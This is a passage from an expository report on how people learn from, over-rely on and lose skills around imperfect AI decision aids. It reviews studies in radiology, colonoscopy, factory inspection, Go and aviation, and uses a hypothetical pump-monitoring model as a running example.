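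The residents' errors fell as AI support increased, and an index of agreement among them rose from 0.67 to 0.79 and then 0.81. Savardi and colleagues call this upskilling, but they did not retest the residents without the AI. Agreement would also have risen if the eight residents had simply copied the AI's ratings.

They also looked at what happened when the AI was wrong. Experienced radiologists had set 2 points as the largest acceptable error. When the AI was off by between 2 and 3 points, the residents seem to have followed it, as their errors grew roughly in step with the AI's. Beyond 3 points the residents' errors levelled off, which the researchers interpret as resilience, but the average error was still above the 2-point limit, at 2.75 points with the AI always on screen and 2.88 with the button.

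A randomised study in the review *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* compared ways of teaching 12 residents to read breast ultrasound. After training, those who had learned with computer-aided diagnosis scored 52, those taught by an expert 54, and those who studied alone 38. It is unclear whether the software was off during the test, and a study of 12 people split into three groups is too small to show that software can replace a teacher.

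Experiments from outside medicine have measured unaided skill more directly, with conflicting results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises several that randomly gave some people access to an AI assistant:

- Shen and Tamkin had professional software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz and were not significantly faster at the work.
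- Contractor and Reyes found the opposite in a supervised trial with 211 people. Access to an assistant raised scores on a test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later.
- Fan and colleagues gave ChatGPT to some of 117 people writing essays. The essays improved, but the writers gained no more knowledge than the others.
- A set of trials with 1,222 participants in total found better performance with AI and worse performance once it was gone, by about 0.42 standard deviations.

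In several of these trials, people who had the assistant explain concepts kept their gains, while those who had it produce the answer or the text did worse once they no longer had it. This fits the meal experiments, but it is weaker evidence because people chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for complete solutions may already have been struggling.

The same problem affects a comparison in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles in which nobody had AI in the final phase. People who had asked for help earlier solved 3.42 items a minute in that phase, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. The study more firmly supports the simpler point that people performed better with the AI on than they could once it was off.

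Nearly all these people were learning something new, whereas experienced staff have a skill to lose. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites a before-and-after study of colonoscopy in which unassisted detection of precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after routine use of AI.

### Learning what no expert knew

So far the AI has taught people things that some expert already knew. A reciprocal loop could in principle also teach them things no expert knows, because a model trained on thousands of pumps may detect a sign of failure that no technician has noticed. People have already learned new things from machines this way in board games.

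In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Its 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators, and players still discuss it. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human has exceeded 3,900 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. A later version of the program, AlphaGo Zero, reached 5,185. Taken at face value, the 1,285-point gap gives a player rated 3,900 an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(1285/400)), or about one win in 1,600 games.

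Strong Go programs became freely available in 2017. *Computers and chess masters* reports a study by Choi and colleagues in which the quality of human moves, after years with little change, rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off two percentage points above the old level in less than two years. Younger players improved the most. Other causes could explain this, but Shin and colleagues compared Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, with their peers outside it. The players in the army did not improve significantly, while their peers did. In another study, Shin and colleagues found that players also made more novel moves after the programs arrived, and that this novelty was associated with better decisions. Players compete without a program's help, so these are gains in unaided performance.

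*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for extracting concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The published version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, describes the target as M − H, the knowledge that machines have and humans lack. The researchers gave four top grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, and all four became better at solving such positions after studying AlphaZero's choices. With only four players, some of that gain could have come from practice, and solving selected positions is a narrower skill than winning games. Still, the results suggest that even players close to the limit of human ability can learn from the program.

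*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* describes games as a rare case in which a machine's discoveries have shaped human strategies. Several features of games make this kind of learning easier than it would be in a plant.

A Go player knows who won when the game ends, and a program can assess any move within seconds. At the pump plant, a technician may not learn the condition of a bearing for weeks, or ever if the fitter throws it away. The player can also repeat a difficult position as often as she likes, but the technician can't replay a bearing's failure to hear how it began. Repetition seems to matter in medicine too. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* compares two studies of students learning to read X-rays with AI. Students who trained on 100 cases became better at finding hip fractures, but those who trained on 15 chest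 films did no better than a control group. At one confirmed fault a month, the technician would need more than eight years to see 100.

The chest X-ray program also had to find many conditions and was less accurate than the program in the other X-ray study. A Go player who disagrees with a superhuman program can assume she is wrong. But 230 of the plant's 300 flags that year were false, so a technician who thinks a flagged pump sounds healthy is usually right. An unfamiliar pattern in the readings could be an error in the model or an early sign of failure that nobody had noticed, and she can find out which only by opening bearings. The plant could speed this up with a library of recordings from inspected bearings, which would let her compare the pattern with known outcomes dozens of times in an afternoon.

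### Learning the model's mistakes

People can learn a false pattern from a model in the same way they learn a true one. Glickman and Sharot (2024) demonstrated this in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, using a task in which people saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether they looked more sad or more happy on average. The right answer was "sad" for exactly half of the sets. Fifty people showed a slight bias, answering "sad" 53% of the time.

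The researchers then trained a neural network on those 5,000 answers, and it answered "sad" for 65% of new sets. The network enlarged the bias because the labels were noisy, matching the truth only 63% of the time. In the extreme case, if the labels were random except that 53% were "sad", the faces wouldn't help to predict them, so the best strategy would be to answer "sad" every time. A network trained on such labels did that. When the researchers trained a network on accurate labels with the same slight bias, the bias stayed at 3 points.

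Another 50 people then worked with the biased network. On each set they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could change their minds. Before working with the network, they had answered "sad" 50% of the time. In the last of six blocks, 61% of the answers they gave before seeing the network's were "sad". People who saw other people's answers instead showed no such change, partly because those answers were less biased. When participants believed that the network's answers came from a person, their rate reached only 55%.

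In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm cut their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised their own estimates by 2 points. The two effects were equally large relative to their starting points, yet participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more. So a technician who has picked up an error from the pump model may not know it, in which case asking her would not reveal it.

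Neither experiment shows whether the bias lasted once people stopped seeing the AI's answers, because they kept seeing them between their own judgements. Glickman and Sharot tested people after exposure only in a third experiment, on social judgements. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, before and after viewing pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. Their choice of white men rose from 32% to 38%, while the choices of a control group that saw abstract patterns did not change significantly. The second test came directly after the pictures, and the researchers leave open how long the effect lasts.

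Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, looked more directly at what happens when the AI is gone. Participants diagnosed a fictitious disease by judging whether a tissue image contained more dark cells or more light ones. The simulated AI was right on 50 of 60 images but always wrong on those with 40% dark cells and 60% light, although people could see the correct answer if they looked carefully. In the first experiment, participants without AI misjudged an average of 0.7 of those ten images, and those with AI misjudged 2.2. In the second, 199 people judged 60 images either with or without the AI, then all judged 25 more without it. Those who had worked with the AI kept making the same error it had made.

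That test also came soon after the training, and the participants were not clinicians. The same process may occur in real medical work. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians' decisions shifted unintentionally after repeated exposure to a model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues think the clinicians intuitively picked up the model's criteria. Whether that helps patients depends on whether the criteria are sound.

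At the pump plant, the technician is most likely to learn the wrong lesson from faults that the model consistently misses. If it never flags slow pumps, she may treat their faint shocks as normal and then pass over them on an inspection round that she does without the model. Nobody opens the bearings to check, because she and the model both consider the pumps healthy. Wrong lessons from false flags are easier to unlearn, because someone may open the bearing and find it sound.

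Warnings help somewhat. In the 2026 experiments, Vicente and Matute told some of 175 students that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and others that it was right 80% of the time. The students who heard about the errors followed fewer wrong recommendations and acquired less of the bias, although the two statements mean the same thing. A general warning that AI can be biased also helped in a second experiment. In a third, people who had received the warning still made more errors than people who had never had the AI's help. A plant could go further by telling technicians where the model fails, for instance that it detects only 40% of faults on slow pumps, and by playing them recordings of the faults it missed.

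## Over-reliance on the model

A technician who knows that the model detects only 40% of faults on slow pumps may still walk past one that it has not flagged. She has other work waiting, and the pump is probably sound. If its bearing is failing, she misses the fault because the model did not flag it, which is called an error of omission. Over-reliance can also lead to an error of commission, in which she acts on a false flag, for example by replacing a sound bearing.

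Errors of commission are easier to discover, since a fitter may notice that the old bearing was sound, and easier to study. In an experiment limited to these errors, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants made an identification, saw advice from an AI, and could then change their answer. They switched to match wrong advice at rates of 9.0% and 3.9% in the two samples.

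### Why operators stop checking

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system too little, and automation bias means letting its output replace one's own weighing of the evidence. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, connects complacency with cases where the system gives no advice and automation bias with cases where its advice is wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), treats the two as overlapping and explains both by how people divide their attention.

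According to the review, complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with an automated task for a person's attention. A controller who only watches pump readings would probably notice more of the model's misses than one who is also answering the radio and starting up a compressor. Complacency affects both experts and beginners, and simple practice does not cure it.

Checking less is also partly a sensible use of time. In the year described earlier, 30 of the 9,700 unflagged pump-weeks contained a fault, or about 1 in 323. If a check takes 20 minutes, the technician would spend about 108 hours checking unflagged pumps for each fault she found. Skipping most of those checks is reasonable for a pump that carries cooling water, but dangerous for one that carries hot solvent. Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* lists workload and the system's reliability and consistency among the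 factors that affect how well people monitor it.

People are also more likely to miss things they seldom find. The trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes Harvard vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe, who says that readers of medical images miss more as disease becomes rarer. Only about 0.4% of women in a North American screening programme have breast cancer, so even if software removed half of the healthy cases, the rate among the rest would rise only to 0.8%. At the pump plant, faults occur in 1% of all pump-weeks, but in only 0.3% of those the model leaves unflagged.

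The evidence on time pressure is less consistent. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which people with less time stayed closer to the AI's suggestion. But *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathology, describes conflicting results and suggests that the effect depends on the task.

### Why rare faults produce many false alarms

Operators can also rely on a model too little, and frequent false alarms are a common reason. How frequent they are depends on the fault rate as well as on the model:

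precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Here r is recall, p is the share of cases with a fault, and f is the share of sound cases that the model flags. The pump model has a recall of 70% and flags 2.3% of sound cases. The table shows the effect of faults becoming rarer while both figures stay fixed.

| Cases with a fault | Precision | False flags for each correct flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 77% | 0.3 |
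| 1 in 100 | 23% | 3.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.9% | 33 |

AI for breast screening also produces many false flags. Imaging Technology News (2025) reports a study in which AI flagged 14.0% of mammograms as high-risk and caught 74.4% of cancers. If 0.4% of the women had cancer, there were about 46 false flags for each correct one. Counting intermediate-risk results as flags raised the share of cancers caught to 94.0%, but it also raised the share of mammograms flagged to 41.8%, or about 110 false flags for each correct one.

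Parasuraman and Riley call neglect of an automated system "disuse" and name false alarms as a common cause. They add that designers often set alarm thresholds without considering how rare the fault is. Honeycutt and colleagues mention an extreme case in which train operators switched off alarms they distrusted. A technician can neglect flags less visibly by leaving them until the end of a shift and then closing them unchecked.

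Suppose she has grown tired of false flags and examines only half of the year's 300, chosen roughly at random. She finds 35 of the 70 flagged faults. With the higher threshold described earlier, the model would flag only 150 pump-weeks, 55 of them correctly, and she could find all 55 with the same number of examinations. A less sensitive model can therefore lead to more repairs if she examines every flag. The 45 faults it misses would still need some other protection.

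An operator who ignores most of the model's flags can still rely on it too much, by taking the absence of a flag as proof that a pump is sound.

### Experts given wrong advice

The strongest recent trials of how experts respond to wrong advice come from mammography rather than control rooms or aircraft maintenance. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer, with suggestions presented as coming from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

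| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that made a case look more suspicious than it was. Diagnostic Imaging notes that nobody read the mammograms without AI. Some of the 12 may have been hard to rate even without it, so the drop does not measure exactly how much harm the suggestions did.

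In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later they read the same cases with a commercial AI. The set included 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 healthy cases that it wrongly marked as suspicious.

On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. On the healthy cases with false marks, the rate of correct clearance rose from 21% to 39% with the AI. This may be because the marks carried scores, and a low score reassured readers about something they would otherwise have found suspicious. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on the full paper, describes a healthy case in which the AI's three marks scored only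 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on it without AI, and two with it.

Eye-tracking showed that readers also paused on slightly fewer points in the cancers that the AI missed, 0.44 a second compared with 0.47. This 6% drop may be too small to explain the whole loss. The trial was small, every reader worked without AI first, and the AI missed 14 of 40 cancers because the researchers had selected difficult cases. Such misses would be less common in ordinary screening. A separate Milan study, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, found that radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases.

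AI can still improve results overall. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists read 150 examinations, half of them with cancer, and were more accurate with AI than without. According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, they spent more time on the areas that the AI marked and less on the rest of the breast. This focus helps when the AI has marked the right place, but it makes radiologists more likely to miss a cancer elsewhere.

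The model's overall benefit to the pump technician would depend on its recall, the share of faults it flags. Suppose she finds 75% of faults alone. With the model on, she finds 95% of the faults it flags and 40% of those it misses. At a recall of 70%, she finds 78.5% of all faults (0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 40), more than she would alone. If drift lowers recall to 60%, she finds only 73% and would do better with the model switched off. Her log would not show this loss, and her habits would be the same as before.

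Experts do not always show such large effects. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Several of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. All four studies without such evidence used experts on tasks that resembled their real work. Three studies of that kind did find automation bias, but their evidence was much weaker. The mammography trials are a strong counterexample, though their readers knew that they were in a test and that mistakes would not harm patients.

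### How over-reliance reaches the training data

When operators' answers become labels, both errors of over-reliance enter the next version of the model. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) studied this with 18 clinicians, who marked each medical term in hospital notes and matched it to one of more than 400,000 standard concepts. No patient was at risk, but checking a machine's proposed labels is similar to the technician's task.

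In the first stage, most clinicians saw ten suggested concepts for each term they marked, and could search for others. For one group, the researchers removed the correct concept from the list in a quarter of the less obvious cases. The clinicians coped well with terms that the software could not handle, searching further for 82% to 85% of them. They were misled more often where they expected the software to succeed. Where the researchers had removed the correct concept, the clinicians searched 73% of the time and marked and labelled only 53% of the terms correctly, compared with 76% in the other groups. Some chose a related but inferior concept, and others recorded that none existed.

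In the second stage, the software marked and labelled the simpler terms in advance, and 85% of its labels were correct. The typical clinician accepted 17% of the wrong labels. For a patient with a persistent cough, ten people accepted the label "persistence", which the vocabulary defines as mental perseverance. Individual acceptance rates ranged from 8% to 58% and had no clear relation to skill in the first stage, so a plant can't assume that its best diagnosticians will check the software's output most carefully.

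The larger effect was on terms that the software had left unmarked. Clinicians with suggestions marked a median of 58% of these, compared with 74% for those without. Only three people worked without suggestions, but comparing each person's results with their own first-stage results shows a difference in the same direction. Clinicians with suggestions marked 12% fewer such terms on average than before, while those without marked 4% more. Yet in the exit survey, everyone with suggestions believed that the software had made the remaining terms easier to find.

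Those unmarked terms are the most valuable for training because the model did not already know them. Levy and colleagues warn that a model trained on such data could become more confident in its own mistakes. Even before these errors grow over later rounds, a single round can do considerable damage at the pump plant. Suppose that technicians confirm all 70 correct flags and, through over-reliance, 20% of the 230 false ones. The new data then contain 116 fault labels, of which 46, or 40%, are wrong. Even a modest tendency to accept false flags spoils a large share of the labels, because false flags outnumber correct ones.

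Over-reliance also depends on how much effort it takes to correct an error. Beck and colleagues had 2,784 online participants check AI-suggested greenhouse-gas figures against tables in company reports. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion accepted more wrong ones. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age or other demographic factors did, and sceptics found more errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites this experiment and adds that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. If the technician can confirm a flag with one click but must fill in a form to dismiss it, the plant is encouraging her to confirm it.

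Asking a second technician may not expose these errors. Beck and colleagues point out that people who see the same suggestion may agree because it influenced them all.

### Measuring reliance

Careful and careless technicians can both have high acceptance rates, so a useful measure of reliance must include both how often a technician follows correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice. The table shows two technicians who each judge 100 recordings from bearings that fitters later opened. The model is right on 80 and wrong on 20.

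| | Technician A | Technician B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Followed correct advice | 76 of 80 (95%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Rejected wrong advice | 16 of 20 (80%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Right answers | 92 | 68 |

Operators A and B both agree with the model 80% of the time, but A is right far more often. B accepts 80% of the model's correct advice and 80% of its wrong advice, so she adds no judgement of her own. She would get 80 answers right if she accepted all of the advice.

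The plant should further split the rejection rate into false flags dismissed and unflagged faults found. The screening readers in the trial by Taib and colleagues improved on one and became much worse on the other, and an average would have hidden the difference. The plant also needs enough cases of wrong advice to measure the rate. With 16 rejections out of 20, the 95% interval for A's true rate runs from about 56% to 94%.

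These rates alone do not show that the model caused a mistake, because a technician might have made the same one unaided. To find out, the plant can record her judgement before she sees the model's flag, then count how often she changes a right answer to a wrong one.

### Explanations and confidence scores

Operators might find it easier to reject a bad answer from the model if they could see why it gave that answer. The best industrial test of this is *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). At a Siemens electronics factory, all 48 workers on one shift each inspected 200 product images for defects such as missing components. Everyone saw a picture of a faultless product and the AI's quality score from 0 to 100. A randomly assigned group also saw a heatmap, which coloured the area where the AI located a possible defect.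 In a second, similar experiment, 113 radiologists looked for lesions in 50 chest X-rays.

| Group | Followed correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, score only | 93.5% | 86.4% |
| Factory workers, score and heatmap | 98.6% | 96.9% |
| Radiologists, score only | 72.4% | 57.7% |
| Radiologists, score and heatmap | 82.1% | 50.8% |

In the factory, heatmaps improved both rates. Workers with heatmaps found 93% of defects, compared with 82% for those who saw only the AI's score. Both groups took about five seconds an image. The AI alone had a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on defective and faultless products) of 95.6%. Workers checking it with only its score did worse than the AI, at 88.6%, while those with heatmaps reached 96.3%.

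Radiologists with heatmaps followed more correct advice but rejected less of the wrong advice. Their balanced accuracy still rose from 79.1% to 83.8%, because the AI was right more often than it was wrong. The difference in rejection rates may be due to chance, and both groups detected 90.4% of the cases with lesions. Even so, the result is a warning that an explanation can make wrong advice more convincing while the overall score improves. The contrast with the factory workers probably arose because they could compare the coloured area with a picture of a faultless product, while the radiologists had no picture of the same patient's healthy lungs.

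Other results are also mixed. In the exercise study by Buçinca and colleagues, comparisons did no more than ordinary explanations to reduce over-reliance. Levy and colleagues marked some suggestions as low-confidence, and these were correct 70% of the time, compared with 90% for the high-confidence ones. Clinicians who saw the marks corrected no more errors than those who did not, and some said they had paid the marks little attention. In lecture slides hosted by NASA, the presenter argues that more extensive automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater trouble when it fails, and proposes transparency as the remedy. The factory experiment supports this proposal where people can quickly check the explanation for themselves.

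The pump technician could check the rate of the shocks with her hand-held instrument. But she mainly visits the pumps on her list, whereas the factory workers looked at every product, whatever its score. An explanation attached to a flag therefore can't help her find a fault on a pump that the model left off the list.

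## Loss of operators' own skill

A technician who visits only the pumps on the model's list gets little practice in deciding which pumps to check. Bainbridge (1983) described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial process control. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can. Operators are left to do the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, watch the automatic system, and take over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill to steady the process and cognitive skill to work out what has gone wrong. Operators used to maintain both skills through routine work, but the machine now does that work, so they come to the hardest cases with less practice than before.

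Bainbridge cites studies of operators moving a process to a new output level. Experienced operators made few adjustments and the output moved smoothly and quickly, but with inexperienced operators it swung above and below the target. She warns that physical skills, and especially their refinements, deteriorate without use. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020), a summary of her argument, adds that people need time to switch from monitoring to controlling, and that something is usually already wrong by the time they have to take over.

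At the pump plant, technicians who check only the pumps that the model flags get more practice in confirming faults but almost none in finding faults that the model has missed. Suppose the plant's four technicians used to listen to all 200 pumps 12 times a year, which made 2,400 checks, or 600 each. Those rounds covered 24% of all pump-weeks, so they would have come across only about 24 of the year's 100 faults. Now the technicians check only the 300 pump-weeks that the model flags, or 75 each, and 70 of those involve a real fault. Each technician therefore examines about 17 failing bearings a year instead of six.

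### Lost skill, missing skill and lapses of attention

Someone who performs poorly without the model may never have learned the skill, rather than lost it. For example, a technician hired after the model arrived may not have learned to pick out a failing bearing by ear. Human Factors 101 lists this among the problems of automation, because staff who never ran a process by hand have no earlier experience to draw on.

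A plant that looks only at averages can overlook the difference between losing a skill and never learning it. Suppose four experienced technicians each recognise 80% of faults unaided. Two retire, and their replacements, who have always worked with the model, each recognise 60%. The average falls to 70%, although nobody's skill has declined. Refresher practice might restore a lost skill, but the two newcomers need to be taught from the beginning. A before-and-after test would not reveal their problem, because they have always worked with the model. The plant would have to compare them with people who trained without it.

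Attention can also fall for a while and then recover. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* reports on doctors in Montreal who examined patients' bowels with a camera, sometimes with AI that marked suspicious spots. The doctors found a precancerous growth in 49.9% of their first three AI-assisted procedures of the day and in 39.9% of later ones. Without AI, the rate stayed at about 40% all day. The doctors would not have lost their skill within a day, so tiredness with the alerts is a more likely explanation. To distinguish such a dip from lost skill, researchers have to test people again after a period without the AI.

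### The Polish colonoscopy study

The most widely discussed measurement of deskilling also comes from colonoscopy rather than industry. Colonoscopy resembles inspection work because a doctor searches a long surface for small defects while software marks possible ones on a screen. The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

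Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was on or off. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and after its introduction. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the AI. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

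| Period | Examinations | With at least one adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.5. The drop was unlikely to be pure chance, but its size is very uncertain. Detection of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, hardly changed (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after), and the doctors found six cancers before and eight after. If the doctors did lose skill, they probably missed mostly less dangerous growths, but advanced adenomas and cancers were too rare for the study to rule out a modest effect on their detection.

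### Did the AI cause the fall?

The centres' workload, as well as their use of AI, changed between the two periods the study compared. Poland suspended its national bowel-screening programme on January 1, 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, 74% more than in the first. Doctors with more examinations to do may have looked less thoroughly. Budzyń and colleagues could not check this because they had no record of withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera out. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a critical appraisal of the study, considers this an important gap.

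The later patients were also younger (median age 59, down from 62), and fewer were women (55%, down from 62%). Adjusting for sex and age group barely changed the result, with the odds of finding an adenoma still 0.69 times what they had been. But the researchers could adjust only for what the centres had recorded, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. Zhou adds that the paper does not make clear whether the later patients examined without AI were chosen at random.

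Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that some of the variation between centres may be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high result to be followed by a more ordinary one. By the study's counts, detection fell by 8.4 and 12.1 points at the two centres that started highest, and by 0.8 and 3.8 points at the other two. Regression to the mean explains the overall fall less well, because chance highs and lows at different centres should roughly cancel out unless the researchers picked centres for their high rates.

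The detection rate with AI on does not establish whether the doctors lost skill. At 25.3%, it was below the unaided rate before the AI arrived, though that difference could be due to chance. The same doctors worked with and without the AI, so a loss of skill would lower detection in both cases, as would hurried examinations or a change in patients.

Many randomised trials have found that AI raises detection, but Budzyń and colleagues conclude that these trials may overestimate the benefit. If the doctors used AI regularly, their unaided results, used for comparison, may have been worse than they would otherwise have been. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before.

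The journal later printed several letters about the study and the researchers' reply. Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the image when AI was on. They infer that doctors wait for the software's marks instead of searching systematically, and worry that trainees may never develop a good search pattern. They also point out that the Polish count left out sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can also lead to cancer. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues agree that the loss might be greater for these lesions, which take more effort to detect. They describe their study as a source of hypotheses and call for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

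### Later results from Norway and Japan

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no lasting change in how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres during a colonoscopy. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away.

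| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it. After its removal, neither group differed reliably from its starting level. For the experienced group, the 95% interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so a loss nearly as large as the Polish one remains possible. The less experienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the third phase, which could have hidden a loss, and three of them contributed only 14 to 25 examinations each to that phase.

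Both studies may be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. A habit of waiting for the software's marks could fade once they are gone. The studies also counted different things. The Polish loss was probably concentrated in less dangerous growths, and the Norwegian trial did not count polyps smaller than 5 millimetres.

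*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,712 examinations over three years at a Japanese hospital that had installed AI in half its examination rooms. Unaided detection did not decline. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved their unaided detection, and the others showed no significant change. This is reassuring about experienced staff who alternate between working with and without AI, though three years of ordinary practice could have offset some loss of skill. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomes the result but notes that it came from a single centre and that the study team included developers of the AI.

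A letter about the Japanese data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), offers a less comforting interpretation. Doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often without AI than with it, and the rate for invasive cancer was more than twice as high. The letter suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. But the comparison was not randomised, so patients with cancer may have been more common in the rooms without AI. The letter is about performance with the AI on, so it does not affect the finding on unaided detection. It does show that the overall detection rate can stay stable while the kinds of growths doctors find change.

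Sánchez says the Polish study is the only direct evidence on lost skill that his searches in July and August 2026 found, but he leaves out the Norwegian and Japanese studies. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, another 2026 review, describes the findings as inconsistent, which is fairer. Unaided detection may decline while doctors use AI regularly, but nobody has shown that the decline lasts. These studies also don't cover doctors who learned with AI from the start, since even the least experienced Norwegian doctors had performed 100 colonoscopies before the trial.

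### Which skills fade fastest

Aviation has a longer history of automation, and pilots do not lose all their skills at the same rate. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots with different amounts of automation switched on. With the autopilot off, the pilots steered by following the computer's instructions. With those instructions off as well, they had to work out from the instruments where to steer. In the hardest condition, all the automation was off, and they also had to keep track of their route in their heads.

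*Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that the pilots' instrument scanning and aircraft control remained strong, even among those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with thinking tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating this mental picture is "flat-out intellectual work". He and his colleagues suggest that pilots may retain this skill better if they actively follow the flight while the automation flies.

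Research from the 1970s on pilots returning from a break found much the same pattern. They kept their well-learned instrument flying skills, but after a few months they had become much worse at recalling procedures, calculating figures and knowing where they were. Bainbridge emphasised the decay of physical skill, which seems to conflict with this finding, but she was concerned mainly with the refinements of that skill, and a pilot can lose some smoothness and still fly safely. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues also cite some evidence that manual flying declines. The safest conclusion is that people keep basic, thoroughly practised movements longest, and lose procedures and mental calculations soonest.

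By analogy, the pump technician would probably still handle her vibration instrument well after a year of following the model's flags. She would be more likely to forget the order of steps for shutting down a leaking solvent pump, or how to diagnose a fault from an odd sound, a low inlet pressure and a recent change of liquid. These are also the skills she would need most if the model failed. The analogy is loose because a flight lasts hours, while a bearing fault develops over weeks and gives her time to look things up.

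*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila et al., 2023) describes an accounting firm whose staff had relied for years on software that automated the bookkeeping of fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. When the firm gave up the software, it found that its accountants could no longer do the work properly. Nobody noticed earlier because the software's results had been good enough that neither staff nor managers had reason to test what the accountants still understood. This is a single case, reconstructed largely from interviews, so it can't show how common the problem is or how quickly it develops. But it does show a whole organisation losing the ability to do a task, which the colonoscopy studies were too short or too narrow to capture.

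### How lost skill damages the labels

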